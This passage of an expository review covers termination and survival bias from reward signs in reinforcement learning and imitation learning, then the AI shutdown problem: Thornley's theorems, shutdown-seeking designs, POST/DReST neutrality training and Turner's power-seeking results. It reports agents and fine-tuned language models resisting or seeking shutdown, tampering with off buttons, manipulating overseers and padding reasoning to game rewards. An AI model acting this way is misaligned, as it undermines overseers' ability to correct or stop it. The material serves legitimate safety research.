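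The reply is correct on this point, and the bookkeeping view has to be stated more carefully as a result. If the ending stays at zero, adding a constant to every step's reward changes how an agent ranks long episodes against short ones, so two agents whose step rewards differ by a constant have different goals. A designer who adds the constant has therefore changed the agent's goal, probably without noticing.

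The reply gives less support to the comparison with the chess robot, which resists being switched off because of what it can still achieve at chess. If an agent avoids an ending because of a default that its designer left in place, its behaviour is evidence about the default. A fair test is to add the same constant to every reward, including the value of the ending. If the agent's attitude to endings stays the same, that attitude comes from the task. Many of the best-documented cases of survival bias fail this test, but the curious Atari agents without a done signal pass it, because they compare one stretch of play with another and the constant affects both equally.

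### Imitators that loop and imitators that quit

Adversarial imitation learning, with its never-negative reward −log(1 − D) and its never-positive reward log D, supplies much of the evidence.

In 2018 Kostrikov and colleagues tested the first formula with the discriminator frozen at D = 0.5 for every move. This made the reward a constant −log 0.5, or about 0.69, which contains no information about the expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it gets into a bad pose, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioural cloning, which learns to copy the expert's moves directly. The same formula failed completely on tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible, even with a working discriminator and 600 human demonstrations.

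Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, extended the check in 2020 to five small grid worlds. In two of them only success ends the episode. The agent walks to a goal square in Empty, and in DoorKey it must first fetch a key and unlock a door. The other three can also end badly:

- In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success.
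- In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door and then the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode either way.
- In DistShift, the agent must cross a room to a goal, and touching lava ends the episode.

The agents learned from 1,000 expert runs of about ten steps each. The table shows the share of test runs in which they completed the task.

| Step reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
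|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), never negative | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant +0.69 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D, never positive | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant −0.69 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| log D − log(1 − D), either sign | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

Episodes with the positive formula almost always ran to the time limit in all five worlds, and it made hardly any difference whether the discriminator had learned about the expert. A constant reward of −0.69 contains no information about the expert, yet agents given it solved Empty every time, because reaching the goal is the only way to stop the losses. In GoToDoor, these agents went to the nearest door. During training, that door was the red one about a quarter of the time, as expected by chance with four doors.

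The reward's sign explains only some of the results in the table. With log D, a trained discriminator raised success from 38% to 93% in GoToDoor and from 0% to 83% in RedBlueDoors, so these agents learned from the demonstrations. Termination bias is still visible in the remaining failures. In GoToDoor, agents with log D had shorter episodes and succeeded less often than agents with the third formula.

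Jena and colleagues call the third formula neutral, and explain its advantage with an idealised discriminator. Suppose first that it pays R for an expert move and nothing for any other. An agent one move from the goal can finish and collect R. Or it can alternate wrong moves with right ones and never finish, which is worth

0 + γR + 0 + γ³R + … = γR/(1 − γ²).

At γ = 0.99, looping returns almost 50R. It returns more than finishing at any discount factor above about 0.618, and most practical systems use a much higher one.

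Now suppose that a wrong move costs R. The same loop is worth

−R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1 + γ),

or about −0.5R at γ = 0.99. Finishing is better at every discount factor. Leaving early through the wrong exit is no better, because the last move then costs R when it could have earned R.

The measured advantage over log D is small. Each figure in the table comes from 60 test runs, 20 from each of three trained agents, so the gaps in the three harder worlds are about two to seven runs. The gap between either formula and the positive one is far too large to be due to chance.

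The neutral formula leaves the reward for ending at zero and gives both positive and negative step rewards, whereas the fix proposed by Kostrikov and colleagues learns a reward for the absorbing state. Whether the neutral formula helps depends on the task. In *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, Wang and Li (2021) compared eight formulas on six simulated control tasks, most of which involve walking or running. They scaled the scores so that an expert scores about 1.

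| Step reward | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | BipedalWalker | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), never negative | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| log D, never positive | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| log D − log(1 − D), either sign | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

The formula that failed in every grid world is the only one of the three that works on all six tasks. In the first four tasks, a fall or a bad pose ends the episode, so an agent has to stay upright to prolong it. In the standard versions of HalfCheetah and Reacher, only the time limit ends an episode, so the agent cannot change when it ends, and all three formulas do about equally well. The bookkeeping view predicts this pattern, since on that view the sign of the reward should matter only where the agent can influence when the episode ends.

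A positive reward can also be too large. Wang and Li tried two positive rewards that rise with D. The first was D itself, which lies between 0 and 1, and the second was e raised to the power D, which lies between 1 and about 2.7. The first scored 1.11 on Ant and 1.08 on Walker2d, and the second scored −0.01 and 0.24. They suspect that giving a reward of at least 1 for every move, however unlike the expert's, damages learning early in training.

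### Three states and nothing else to learn

The two early-termination tests in *DERAIL*, by Freire and colleagues, remove nearly all the difficulties that robots and grid worlds involve besides endings. Each test has only three states, so the agent only has to learn whether to end the episode early.

Each of the three GAIL implementations failed one of the two tests, although it was trained on demonstrations from an expert that made the right choice in both. The bias of the learned reward overrode the demonstrations, even in a task with a single real decision.

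The tests also exposed a flaw in a method that learns from comparisons. The method shows a judge pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, and a network learns a reward that would explain the judge's choices. The software compared clips of equal length and ignored early endings. Because every step in these tests gave the same reward, every pair was a tie, so the network learned nothing and kept the reward set by its random initial settings. Over 15 runs, some agents matched the expert and others did no better than chance. Whether an agent stayed or left depended on those random settings rather than on any instrumental reason.

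Researchers know about the problem but haven't settled on one way of handling it. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search for better reward formulas. Of the four existing formulas they started from, one is always positive, one is always negative and two can take either sign. For simulated robots, they followed earlier practice and fixed every episode at 1,000 steps so that no agent could gain by changing the length. They left the length variable for MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games, because fixing it made performance significantly worse. The endings may have been giving the agents useful information about the task, or a bias may have been helping them. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a reward between 0 and 1 and presents its positive sign as an advantage.

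### People who praise too much

The sign of a reward can also come from human habits. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) studied agents whose only reward comes from a person who watches them and presses one key for +1 and another for −1. Each agent builds a model of these rewards and plans with it.

People training an agent tend to reward it more than they punish it. Knox and Stone looked back at 46 trainers from two earlier experiments, one with Tetris and one with mountain car, in which a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Forty-five had given more positive reward than negative, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game had given mostly positive reward.

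Praise can lead an agent to avoid the goal when reaching it ends the episode. If walking in a circle earns an average of 0.5 per step, then at γ = 0.99 the circle is worth about 50, and the route to the goal may well be worth less. At γ = 1 the circle is worth an infinite amount, which exceeds any finite reward for reaching the goal. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit and write that an agent that reaches the goal "is exiting a world rich with positive reward".

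They first trained new agents on the reward models of the 19 mountain car trainers, using different discount factors. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. However, the original trainers had worked with an agent that considered only the immediate reward, and they might have used the keys differently with a more far-sighted one.

A second experiment dealt with this by having people train agents live. Forty-two workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, taught a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 squares. Each trainer used one of five discount factors. All the agents with γ = 0 and most of those with γ = 0.7 had a good chance of learning the route, but success fell steeply as the discount factor rose. Each group had only seven to ten people, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is very unlikely to be due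 to chance.

At each discount factor, the agents that never reached the water had trainers with the highest ratios of praise to punishment. One trainer reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. By the end, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one positive circuit, and so did half of the models from trainers who had punished more than they praised. People apparently have difficulty giving feedback that leaves no positive circuits.

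Knox and Stone then changed the task so that the robot returned to the start after reaching the goal and the algorithm kept counting rewards, much as Burda and colleagues later did with Atari games. With 107 new trainers, agents did about equally well at every discount factor below 1, and the highest rate of full success came at γ = 0.99. The results changed because reaching the goal no longer stopped the agent from earning more praise, not because people had become better at giving rewards.

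Another version added a pit closer to the start than the goal is. When falling into the pit ends the episode, a trainer who only punishes will teach the robot to jump in. At γ = 0.99, agents again did much better when the episode continued after a fall or a success than when it ended.

Making the task continuing did not solve every problem. One planning algorithm mostly updated its estimates for squares near the robot, as practical methods for large problems tend to do. It took a median of 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for an algorithm that updated every square. Knox and Stone suspect this is because all value estimates start at 0. When rewards are mostly positive, the squares the robot has visited soon have higher estimates than the ones it hasn't, so it stays near the start even though no ending is involved.

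These experiments also bear on who sets the value of an ending. Knox and Stone mention the option of giving a positive reward in the absorbing state, and consider it arguably more natural than zero for an animal, which can move on to another rewarding activity when it finishes one. They point out that letting the task continue is equivalent to valuing the ending at the discounted return the agent can expect from a fresh start. For a robot that really will start again, that value is correct and zero is a mistake. After a permanent shutdown there is no fresh start to determine the value, so the reply that somebody must choose it is stronger in that case.

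### Endings in newer systems

Something similar happens when language models learn to reason. Some training methods use a second model to score each step of an answer and add up the scores. The end of the answer corresponds to the end of an episode, and the model being trained controls when it comes. If the scores are positive, every extra step raises the total. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that models trained on step scores produced unnecessary reasoning steps and nonsensical text. Clipping the rewards and bounding their total reduced the problem.

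*Stop Summation* (2025) describes the opposite failure. Training methods often subtract a baseline, such as an average reward, so that only better-than-usual results encourage a behaviour. Here, the method subtracted it at every step. Suppose two answers both earn a total of 1 and the baseline is 0.2 per step. A two-step answer keeps 0.6, while a ten-step answer gets −1. The model learned to put its whole answer into one very large step. The baseline caused this, not the sign of the original scores, but subtracting it at every step has the same effect as adding a negative constant to each step's reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, finds both patterns in several studies, with no gain in the accuracy of the answers.

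Scoring an ending at zero isn't always an error, though. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies robots that learn to reach goals by contrastive learning, a method that compares the futures that follow different actions. If a failure ends a run, the futures after that point are missing, and the usual method doesn't account for how much is missing. If a robot survives a jump only half the time but always reaches the goal when it survives, the jump looks perfect because the method compares only the futures that exist.

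The paper finds that this leads to systematic overestimates. Its correction restores the missing probability to the calculation, using only the signal that a failure has occurred. The correction improved both survival and goal-reaching in navigation and walking tasks. The missing probability is the same kind of gap that Martin and colleagues found in AIXI's predictions. Zero is the right value for the missing part when a robot has to reach a destination, because a wrecked robot never reaches it.

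## The view that any preference about when to stop is the problem

A third view is that the real fault is the agent's attitude towards endings, which it has whatever value the designer gives them. Survival bias and termination bias, which look like opposites, are both preferences about whether to stop, and an agent with either one will act on it if it gets the chance. It makes no difference to a person trying to switch the agent off whether the preference comes from curiosity, a default in the code or a sensible goal.

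On this view, a safe agent must meet two demands, which *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states for an AI assistant that receives shutdown instructions. The assistant should never block a shutdown that is called for or cause one that isn't. An agent that does nothing meets both demands, so the hard part is building one that meets them and also does useful work.

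### Three actions at a shutdown button

The central result is a theorem in *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) about an agent whose training is over. The agent faces a button that would shut it down. It can leave the button alone, in which case it expects people to press it with some probability. It can also try to prevent the press, which lowers that probability, or try to cause it, which raises the probability. The three actions affect nothing else.

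According to the theorem, an agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent the pressing. An agent that prefers the outcome in which someone presses the button will reliably try to cause it. The proof makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
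- It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges an action by what it expects to do or get next.
- It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B.
- Moving probability between prospects that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
- It does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.

Under these assumptions, each action leads to one of the same two outcomes, with probabilities that depend on the action, so the agent picks the action most likely to produce the outcome it prefers. An agent that maximises expected return satisfies all six assumptions, provided it gets no reward or penalty for touching the button.

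In the running example, suppose the agent can no longer exit by choice, and the only way out at the start is a button that ends the episode with a return of 0. If nobody presses the button, the agent takes the better of the goal and the loop. People press it with probability 50% if the agent leaves it alone, 10% if the agent tries to prevent a press and 90% if the agent tries to cause one.

| Step reward | Return from going on | Prevent | Leave alone | Cause |
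|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 25 | 22.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| −0.5 | 7.5 | 6.75 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | −5 | −4.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

The most reward an agent would give up to tamper depends on what would happen otherwise. If people were certain to press the button, the agent at +0.5 would give up as much as 25 for a sure way to prevent it, and the agent at −0.5 would give up as much as 7.5. If people were certain to leave the button alone, the agent at −3 would give up as much as 5 for a sure way to cause a shutdown.

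The agent in the row for −0.5 has neither bias. It walks to the goal, as its designer intended, but it still interferes with the button. Tuning the step reward until an agent does its task properly therefore doesn't make the agent safe to switch off.

The theorem applies only to agents that know about the button and can affect it. Thornley's example of a system it does not cover is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, because MuZero cannot interfere with its own shutdown whatever its goals are.

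Thorstad also points out that nobody in the model has asked the agent to shut down. A dog may prefer to eat something foul off the pavement and yet drop it when told to. An urgent request to stop is also evidence that carrying on would end badly, and an agent that takes this into account may come to prefer shutdown. An agent that cares about human preferences would also violate the last assumption, because it would object to tampering after a request. This is a fair limit on the theorem for systems that have learned a good deal about people, but it doesn't help with the agent in the table, whose reward doesn't depend on requests.

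### Why a tie is not enough

At a step reward of −2, the agent has no reason to touch the button, but a small change in the bonus at the goal gives it one. If the bonus rises from 10 to 10.01, the agent tries to prevent the button from being pressed, and if the bonus falls to 9.99, the agent tries to get it pressed.

Thornley's second theorem is that such ties are always fragile when an agent's preferences are complete. Completeness means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. If it is indifferent, anything better than one of them is also better than the other.

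Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. It can have a short run or a long one and find between 0 and 5 facts in either, which makes 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. To be useful, the agent should prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. Each short run can then tie with only one long run, so the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, and by the first theorem it may act on that preference.

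An agent that maximises return has complete preferences, because any two returns are either equal or one is larger. Changing the sign of the reward, or giving the ending a fixed value other than zero, changes when stopping and continuing are tied, but a small change in either return would still break the tie.

A third theorem casts doubt on whether the sacrifice involved in tampering would deter patient agents, meaning agents that will accept less now for more later. If the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, it will give up the 50 and use the first step to prevent a shutdown at the second, so that it can discover the 101. An agent that discounts in the usual way has this preference if its discount factor is above about 0.5. Less patient agents would give up less to interfere, but they would also be worse at any job that takes planning.

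Designers could instead train the agent to dislike tampering, which breaks the sixth assumption. Thornley doubts this would be reliable. An agent that learned not to block a person's path to the button might still mislead that person, make threats or build a decoy button. There is no simple formula for what counts as tampering, so the agent could learn to avoid particular tricks rather than tampering in general. The aversion might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually large gain.

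Another option is to reset the value of shutdown in each situation so that it always equals the value of continuing. In the running example, shutdown would give 25 at +0.5, 7.5 at −0.5 and −5 at −3. This approach, known as utility indifference, breaks the first assumption because the value of shutdown now depends on what else the agent could do. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) point out that such an agent acts as if shutdown were impossible, so it has no incentive to keep its off switch working.

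### Agents built to seek shutdown

If the agent is bound to have a preference about when to stop, a designer could choose the less dangerous one. Martin and colleagues, who had shown that negative rewards make their idealised agent seek certain death, suggest using this as a tripwire, a safety mechanism that stops a system when it does something forbidden or becomes too capable. Someone usually has to specify the condition that triggers a tripwire, and a sufficiently intelligent system might find a way around any such condition. An agent with negative rewards needs no specified condition because it would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, instead of improving itself further.

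They call the proposal tentative and concede that an agent bent on self-destruction is itself a safety risk. Giving such an agent a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem.

The agent's beliefs about death can also change. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI becomes steadily more confident that its world is safe as it survives one risk after another, because it can never observe its own death, the one event that would prove otherwise. If it starts by giving equal odds to a world with a 10% risk of death at each step and a world with no risk, then after surviving 20 steps it gives the risky world only about an 11% chance. An agent that sought death by taking risks would therefore become less confident that they would kill it, although it could still believe that some action it had never tried would be fatal.

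Goldstein and Robinson (2024) develop the idea further in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, proposing to give an AI shutdown as its only final goal and then put obstacles in its way. For example, designers worried about hacking could lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens only to someone who can break cryptographic codes, and offer the AI access in return for completed tasks. The AI would work on the tasks unless it learned to hack, in which case it would open the safe and shut itself down, and the designers would learn that their precautions were too weak.

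Another advantage of shutdown as a goal is that an AI that has shut down cannot keep checking whether it succeeded. An AI told to make at least a thousand paperclips may make a million, be 99.999% sure of success, and still use up resources to reduce the remaining doubt.

The agent at −3 in the running example shows both the promise of this approach and the trouble with it. If it has no exit and no button, it does the task because reaching the goal is the quickest way to end the episode and stop losing points. Its return is −5, against −150 for the loop. But if a supervisor will switch it off after a single step of bad behaviour, the agent misbehaves, because that gives a return of −3 instead of −5.

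Goldstein and Robinson take this worry from earlier work by Soares and colleagues, who rejected shutdown-seeking agents because they would manipulate people. Goldstein and Robinson give the example of an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals but produces disturbing pictures to get someone to turn it off. They reply that this failure is safe, so designers can adjust the environment and try again. They also suggest a "slow shutdown", which reduces the AI's computing power until it is almost off and can do nothing to speed up the process. In the numerical example, a delay of one extra step is enough to make the goal the better choice again, because two steps at −3 come to −6.

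That fix works only if the designers know how long each kind of misbehaviour takes to get a reaction, and the agent may find kinds they haven't thought of. Thornley and colleagues add that a shutdown-seeking AI might try to make sure nobody could turn it back on, and do serious harm in the process. Goldstein and Robinson see a related danger in an AI that regards all its copies as itself, and so has a reason to destroy them too. They also accept that their AI may resist having its goal changed, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down.

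If designers reward an agent for pressing a shutdown button, it may learn to value the pressing and disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson mention the negative rewards of Martin and colleagues as a possible way to avoid this, since these rewards make the agent seek the ending itself.

### Preferences only within each length

Thornley's own solution gives up completeness. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in an agent's run, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

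"Preference" here describes behaviour only. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. When the outcomes are certain, a POST agent therefore picks a length at random and then picks the best trajectory of that length.

This lack of preference differs from a tie, which any improvement to one option would break. Someone may choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No assignment of numbers to the three flavours can reproduce this pattern. A large enough change, such as raisins in the mint, would still end most people's indecision, but it would never end a POST agent's. In the running example, even a bonus of a million at the goal would not make the agent prefer to go on.

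Thornley argues that a POST agent, which chooses its length at random, would not choose at random whether to resist being switched off. Real choices are nearly always between gambles, since no action settles for certain when the agent will stop. Thornley argues that the agent will be neutral when it faces gambles, meaning that it never gives anything up to shift probability from one length to another. Doing so would be like letting a coin decide between two options and then paying someone to bias the coin.

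Suppose the agent at +0.5 loses 1 point if it tampers with the button. An ordinary agent tampers anyway, because lowering the chance of shutdown from 50% to 10% raises its expected return by 10. A neutral agent compares its options separately for each episode length. If it tampers and someone still presses the button, it ends with −1 instead of 0. If it tampers and nobody presses the button, it goes round the loop and ends with 24 instead of 25. Tampering leaves it worse off at each length, so it leaves the button alone. The argument depends on the agent always losing something by tampering, which Thornley and colleagues list among their assumptions.

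A stronger version of the condition, Neutrality+, requires the agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring how its actions affect the chances of different episode lengths. Such an agent behaves roughly like a person who is certain that nothing they do can change when they will die. That person still has reasons to work, plan and save.

Incomplete preferences have a known weakness. An agent could swap mint with chips for pistachio, then swap the pistachio for plain mint, and end up worse off than it started. A clever agent might notice this and complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley answers that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it, for example by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Some philosophers consider this irrational because it lets past choices affect present ones, but designers only need an agent that can follow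 such a plan, whether or not doing so is rational.

A commenter on Thornley's online post about the proposal, also called *The shutdown problem*, raises two objections that are harder to answer. First, a neutral agent has to judge its actions by assuming it will run for a given time, which can lead to strange choices when that assumption is wildly implausible, such as when people would have to leave it on after seeing it do something terrible. Second, neutrality stops the agent from making sacrifices to avoid shutdown, but the agent might still deceive people because deception helps however long it runs, and avoid shutdown as a side effect.

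### A reward for varying the length

Ordinary rewards cannot teach an agent to choose at random, because in a fully observable task there is always a best policy that takes the same action every time. Thornley and colleagues address this with a reward called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST).

They tested it in small grids containing coins. In the main one, a run ends after 4 steps unless the agent steps on a button that adds 4 more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. The agent plays the same grid 64 times in a row. It cannot remember earlier runs or tell which one it is in. In run number i, a coin of value c gives the reward

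λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose, so the best short run and the best long run start out equal. N is the number of earlier runs with that length, and k is the number of available lengths, in this case two. If the agent had spread its earlier runs evenly, N would equal (i − 1)/k and the first factor would be 1. The constant λ is 0.9, so the factor is below 1 for a length the agent has used more often than an even spread would give, and above 1 for a length it has used less often.

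Suppose the agent has chosen only short runs so far and always takes the best coin. The table shows what its next run would earn.

| Run | Another short run | A first long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1.17 |

Four short runs earn 3.70 in total. Alternating between short and long runs would earn 4.11, but the agent cannot alternate because the second run looks exactly like the first. It can instead toss a fair coin before each run, which earns 4.01 on average. The gap grows with more runs, and over 64 of them, always choosing the same length earns about 19, while tossing a coin earns about 67.

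Taking a smaller coin never increases the reward, because the factor that multiplies the coin's value is always positive. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy for this reward chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible within each.

They score agents on two measures. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of episode length. With two lengths, it ranges from 0 if the agent always chooses the same one to 1 if it chooses each equally often. Usefulness is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available in the length it chose. After training, ten agents with DReST averaged 0.99 on neutrality and 0.90 on usefulness, while ten agents with an ordinary coin reward averaged 0.20 and 0.94. The ordinary agents almost always pressed the button that delayed the end, and the DReST agents pressed it about half the time. Both groups learned to collect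 coins at about the same speed.

Dividing by m requires knowing the best possible result for each length, which designers won't know for complicated tasks. The researchers therefore tried leaving the division out, with one coin worth 1 and the other worth anything from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as one coin was worth no more than ten times the other. A score of 0.5 is a looser standard than it sounds, because an agent that chooses the same length 89% of the time also reaches it. They argue that choosing between lengths at lopsided odds is still enough, since an agent that leaves the choice to chance at all has no reason to give anything up to shift the odds further.

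### From grids to language models

A table of actions for one small grid shows little about how an agent would behave somewhere new. In 2026 Cullen and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, trained neural networks with DReST and tested them on grids they had not seen. Agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, scored 0.75 on neutrality, and those trained with A2C, another standard algorithm, scored 0.77. Both scored 0.74 on usefulness. Agents trained with an ordinary reward scored close to 0 on neutrality. To the researchers' surprise, they were also less useful than the DReST agents, which scored 11% higher on usefulness with PPO and 18% higher with A2C. Choosing randomly may have stopped the DReST networks from memorising their training grids.

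Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of the 2,048 training prompts offered four options, a good and a bad short run and a good and a bad long run. Before training, Qwen gave the long runs a probability of 99.5% and Llama gave them 79%. After training, on new kinds of task, these probabilities were 49% and 50%, and both models almost never chose a bad option.

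The more informative test used 500 prompts of a kind that had not appeared in training, in which the model could give up some of its score to influence when it would shut down. Suppose it has an even chance of a short run worth 4 or a long run worth 10, for an average of 7. By interfering, it can raise the chance of the long run to 90%, but the runs are then worth only 3 and 9. A model that maximises its expected score should interfere because the average rises to 8.4, while a neutral one should not because the score is lower at each length.

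| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of interfering | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts where interfering was the likeliest choice | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

Training on guaranteed outcomes thus changed how the models handled gambles, as Thornley's argument predicts. But a neutral agent never gives anything up to influence shutdown, and a model that still gives interference a probability of 30% would often interfere if it sampled its answers. Llama also generalized too broadly, becoming reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so gave a better result at every length, where a neutral agent should go ahead. In an earlier version of the experiment, the prompts stated that the model could keep itself running by influencing a human overseer, and training cut the rate at which it chose to do so from 91% to 47%. These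 were all written scenarios with the scores spelled out, so the models had nothing of their own to lose.

### What neutrality costs

The usefulness score doesn't count what an agent loses by choosing a shorter run. In the main coin grid, an ordinary agent nearly always takes the long run and collects the coin worth 3. A perfect DReST agent collects that coin half the time and the coin worth 2 the other half, for an average of 2.5. Both get the maximum usefulness score, because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length.

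This is Thorstad's main objection to the proposal. In his example, a run lasts 2 steps, and a button extends it to 5. The agent can reach one coin in 2 steps and both in 5. An ordinary agent presses the button and takes both coins, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time. If each coin is worth 1, the neutral agent averages 1.5 instead of 2. If the second coin is worth 99, it averages 50.5 instead of 100, and the loss grows without limit as the coin becomes more valuable. With two possible lengths, the neutral agent never loses more than half of the best result, but it can lose a larger share when there are more lengths.

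Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who argues that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not the authorities jail you, you would be better off with the money. This argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely, just as the neutral agent ignores that it could make its run longer. Thorstad argues that longer runs are often better for everyone because a helpful agent can do more good in them.

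Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They keep it because an agent that collected the most coins overall would have to choose the longer run every time, and that preference might lead it to resist shutdown. A neutral agent doesn't interfere with shutdown because it ignores its influence on the length of the run.

To argue that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense, Cullen and colleagues rely on Thornley's argument that these agents can still pursue goals effectively. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ takes the chances of a long run and a short one as given, and plans for both. Thornley's example is an agent that aims to put money in its user's bank account. It would still prefer more money to less at every run length, and it can learn to finish tasks sooner rather than later. Cullen and colleagues haven't tested this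 yet, but they plan to measure how much neutral agents achieve when the score doesn't depend on run length.

How much is lost in practice probably depends on what counts as a shutdown. If a flat battery counts, a neutral robot won't go out of its way to recharge just to keep working. The loss is worse if finishing the task counts. In the running example, reaching the goal ends the episode after 5 steps and the loop ends it after 50, so a POST agent offered the exit, the goal and the loop would choose among them at random and reach the goal only a third of the time. A designer can avoid this by letting the agent keep running after it reaches the goal, so that only the off switch determines the episode's length.

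## Whether survival helps most goals or only those with positive reward

If avoiding an ending is a convergent means, it should help agents with many different goals, including agents that lose a little reward at every step. If the avoidance comes from the way software scores endings, it should appear when step rewards are positive and disappear or reverse when they are negative. The distinction matters less on the third view, because by Thornley's theorem an agent that prefers either outcome will interfere with its off switch, but a designer still needs to know which preference to expect.

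Turner and colleagues give the most precise version of the claim that survival helps most goals. Their theorems about optimal policies do not depend on the sign of the reward.

### Shutdown as a state with its own reward

In their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a state's reward on every step it spends there. A terminal state is one where every action leaves the agent where it is. A 1-cycle is a state where at least one action leaves the agent where it is, so the agent can stay there forever. Every terminal state is therefore a 1-cycle, but the agent can leave some 1-cycles. For example, a robot idling in the middle of a room can move away.

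Turner and colleagues treat shutdown as a terminal state. An agent that is off keeps receiving the off state's reward forever, and that reward could be any number, such as 0, 7 or −3, as in any other state. A done signal instead gives every ending a value of zero, whatever the other rewards are.

Their smallest example has a starting point with three ways out and no way back. One leads to the off state. Another leads to a room on the left with two states, only one of which lets the agent stay put. The third leads to a room on the right with two states, and the agent can stay in either. To compare these places, Turner and colleagues define a quantity they write as POWER:

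POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the best return the agent can get from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent gets whatever it does next. The average is over many possible reward functions, and the factor in front turns the result into a reward per step.

Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. From the off state, the agent collects the same reward forever, which averages 1/2. From a state in the right-hand room, it can choose the larger of two rewards and keep collecting it, which averages 2/3. In the left-hand room, it can collect one of the two rewards at most every other step, so a patient agent averages about 0.58.

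So the off state has the lowest POWER even though its average reward is the same as every other state's. Its POWER is a sixth of a point lower than the right-hand room's because an agent in the off state has no choice. If the rewards ran from −1 to 0 instead, the off state's POWER would be −1/2 and the right-hand room's would be −1/3, so the gap would still be a sixth. An agent would still do better, on average, in the right-hand room than in the off state, even if every state had a negative reward.

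### What "most reward functions" means

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take one reward function and rearrange its numbers among the states in every possible way. They call the resulting set an orbit. One option is better than another for most reward functions if, in every orbit, it is better under at least as many reward functions as it is worse.

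*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man to illustrate how most reward assignments can favor survival. The game ends when the player is killed by a nearby ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. Suppose the rewards for these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0, in some order. Of the six possible assignments, two give the highest reward to being killed by the ghost and four give it to eating a fruit, so survival is favored in four of the six. The count would be the same if the rewards were −10, −15 and −20.

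The theorem about shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward per step over an endless future, which is the limit as γ approaches 1. Any finite stretch of rewards disappears in that average, so only where the agent ends up matters. Turner and colleagues prove that these agents tend not to end up in any given 1-cycle when they could reach others. An agent can usually still pass through a state without settling there, as the robot does when it crosses the middle of the room. But it can't leave a terminal state once it enters, so it tends to avoid that state altogether.

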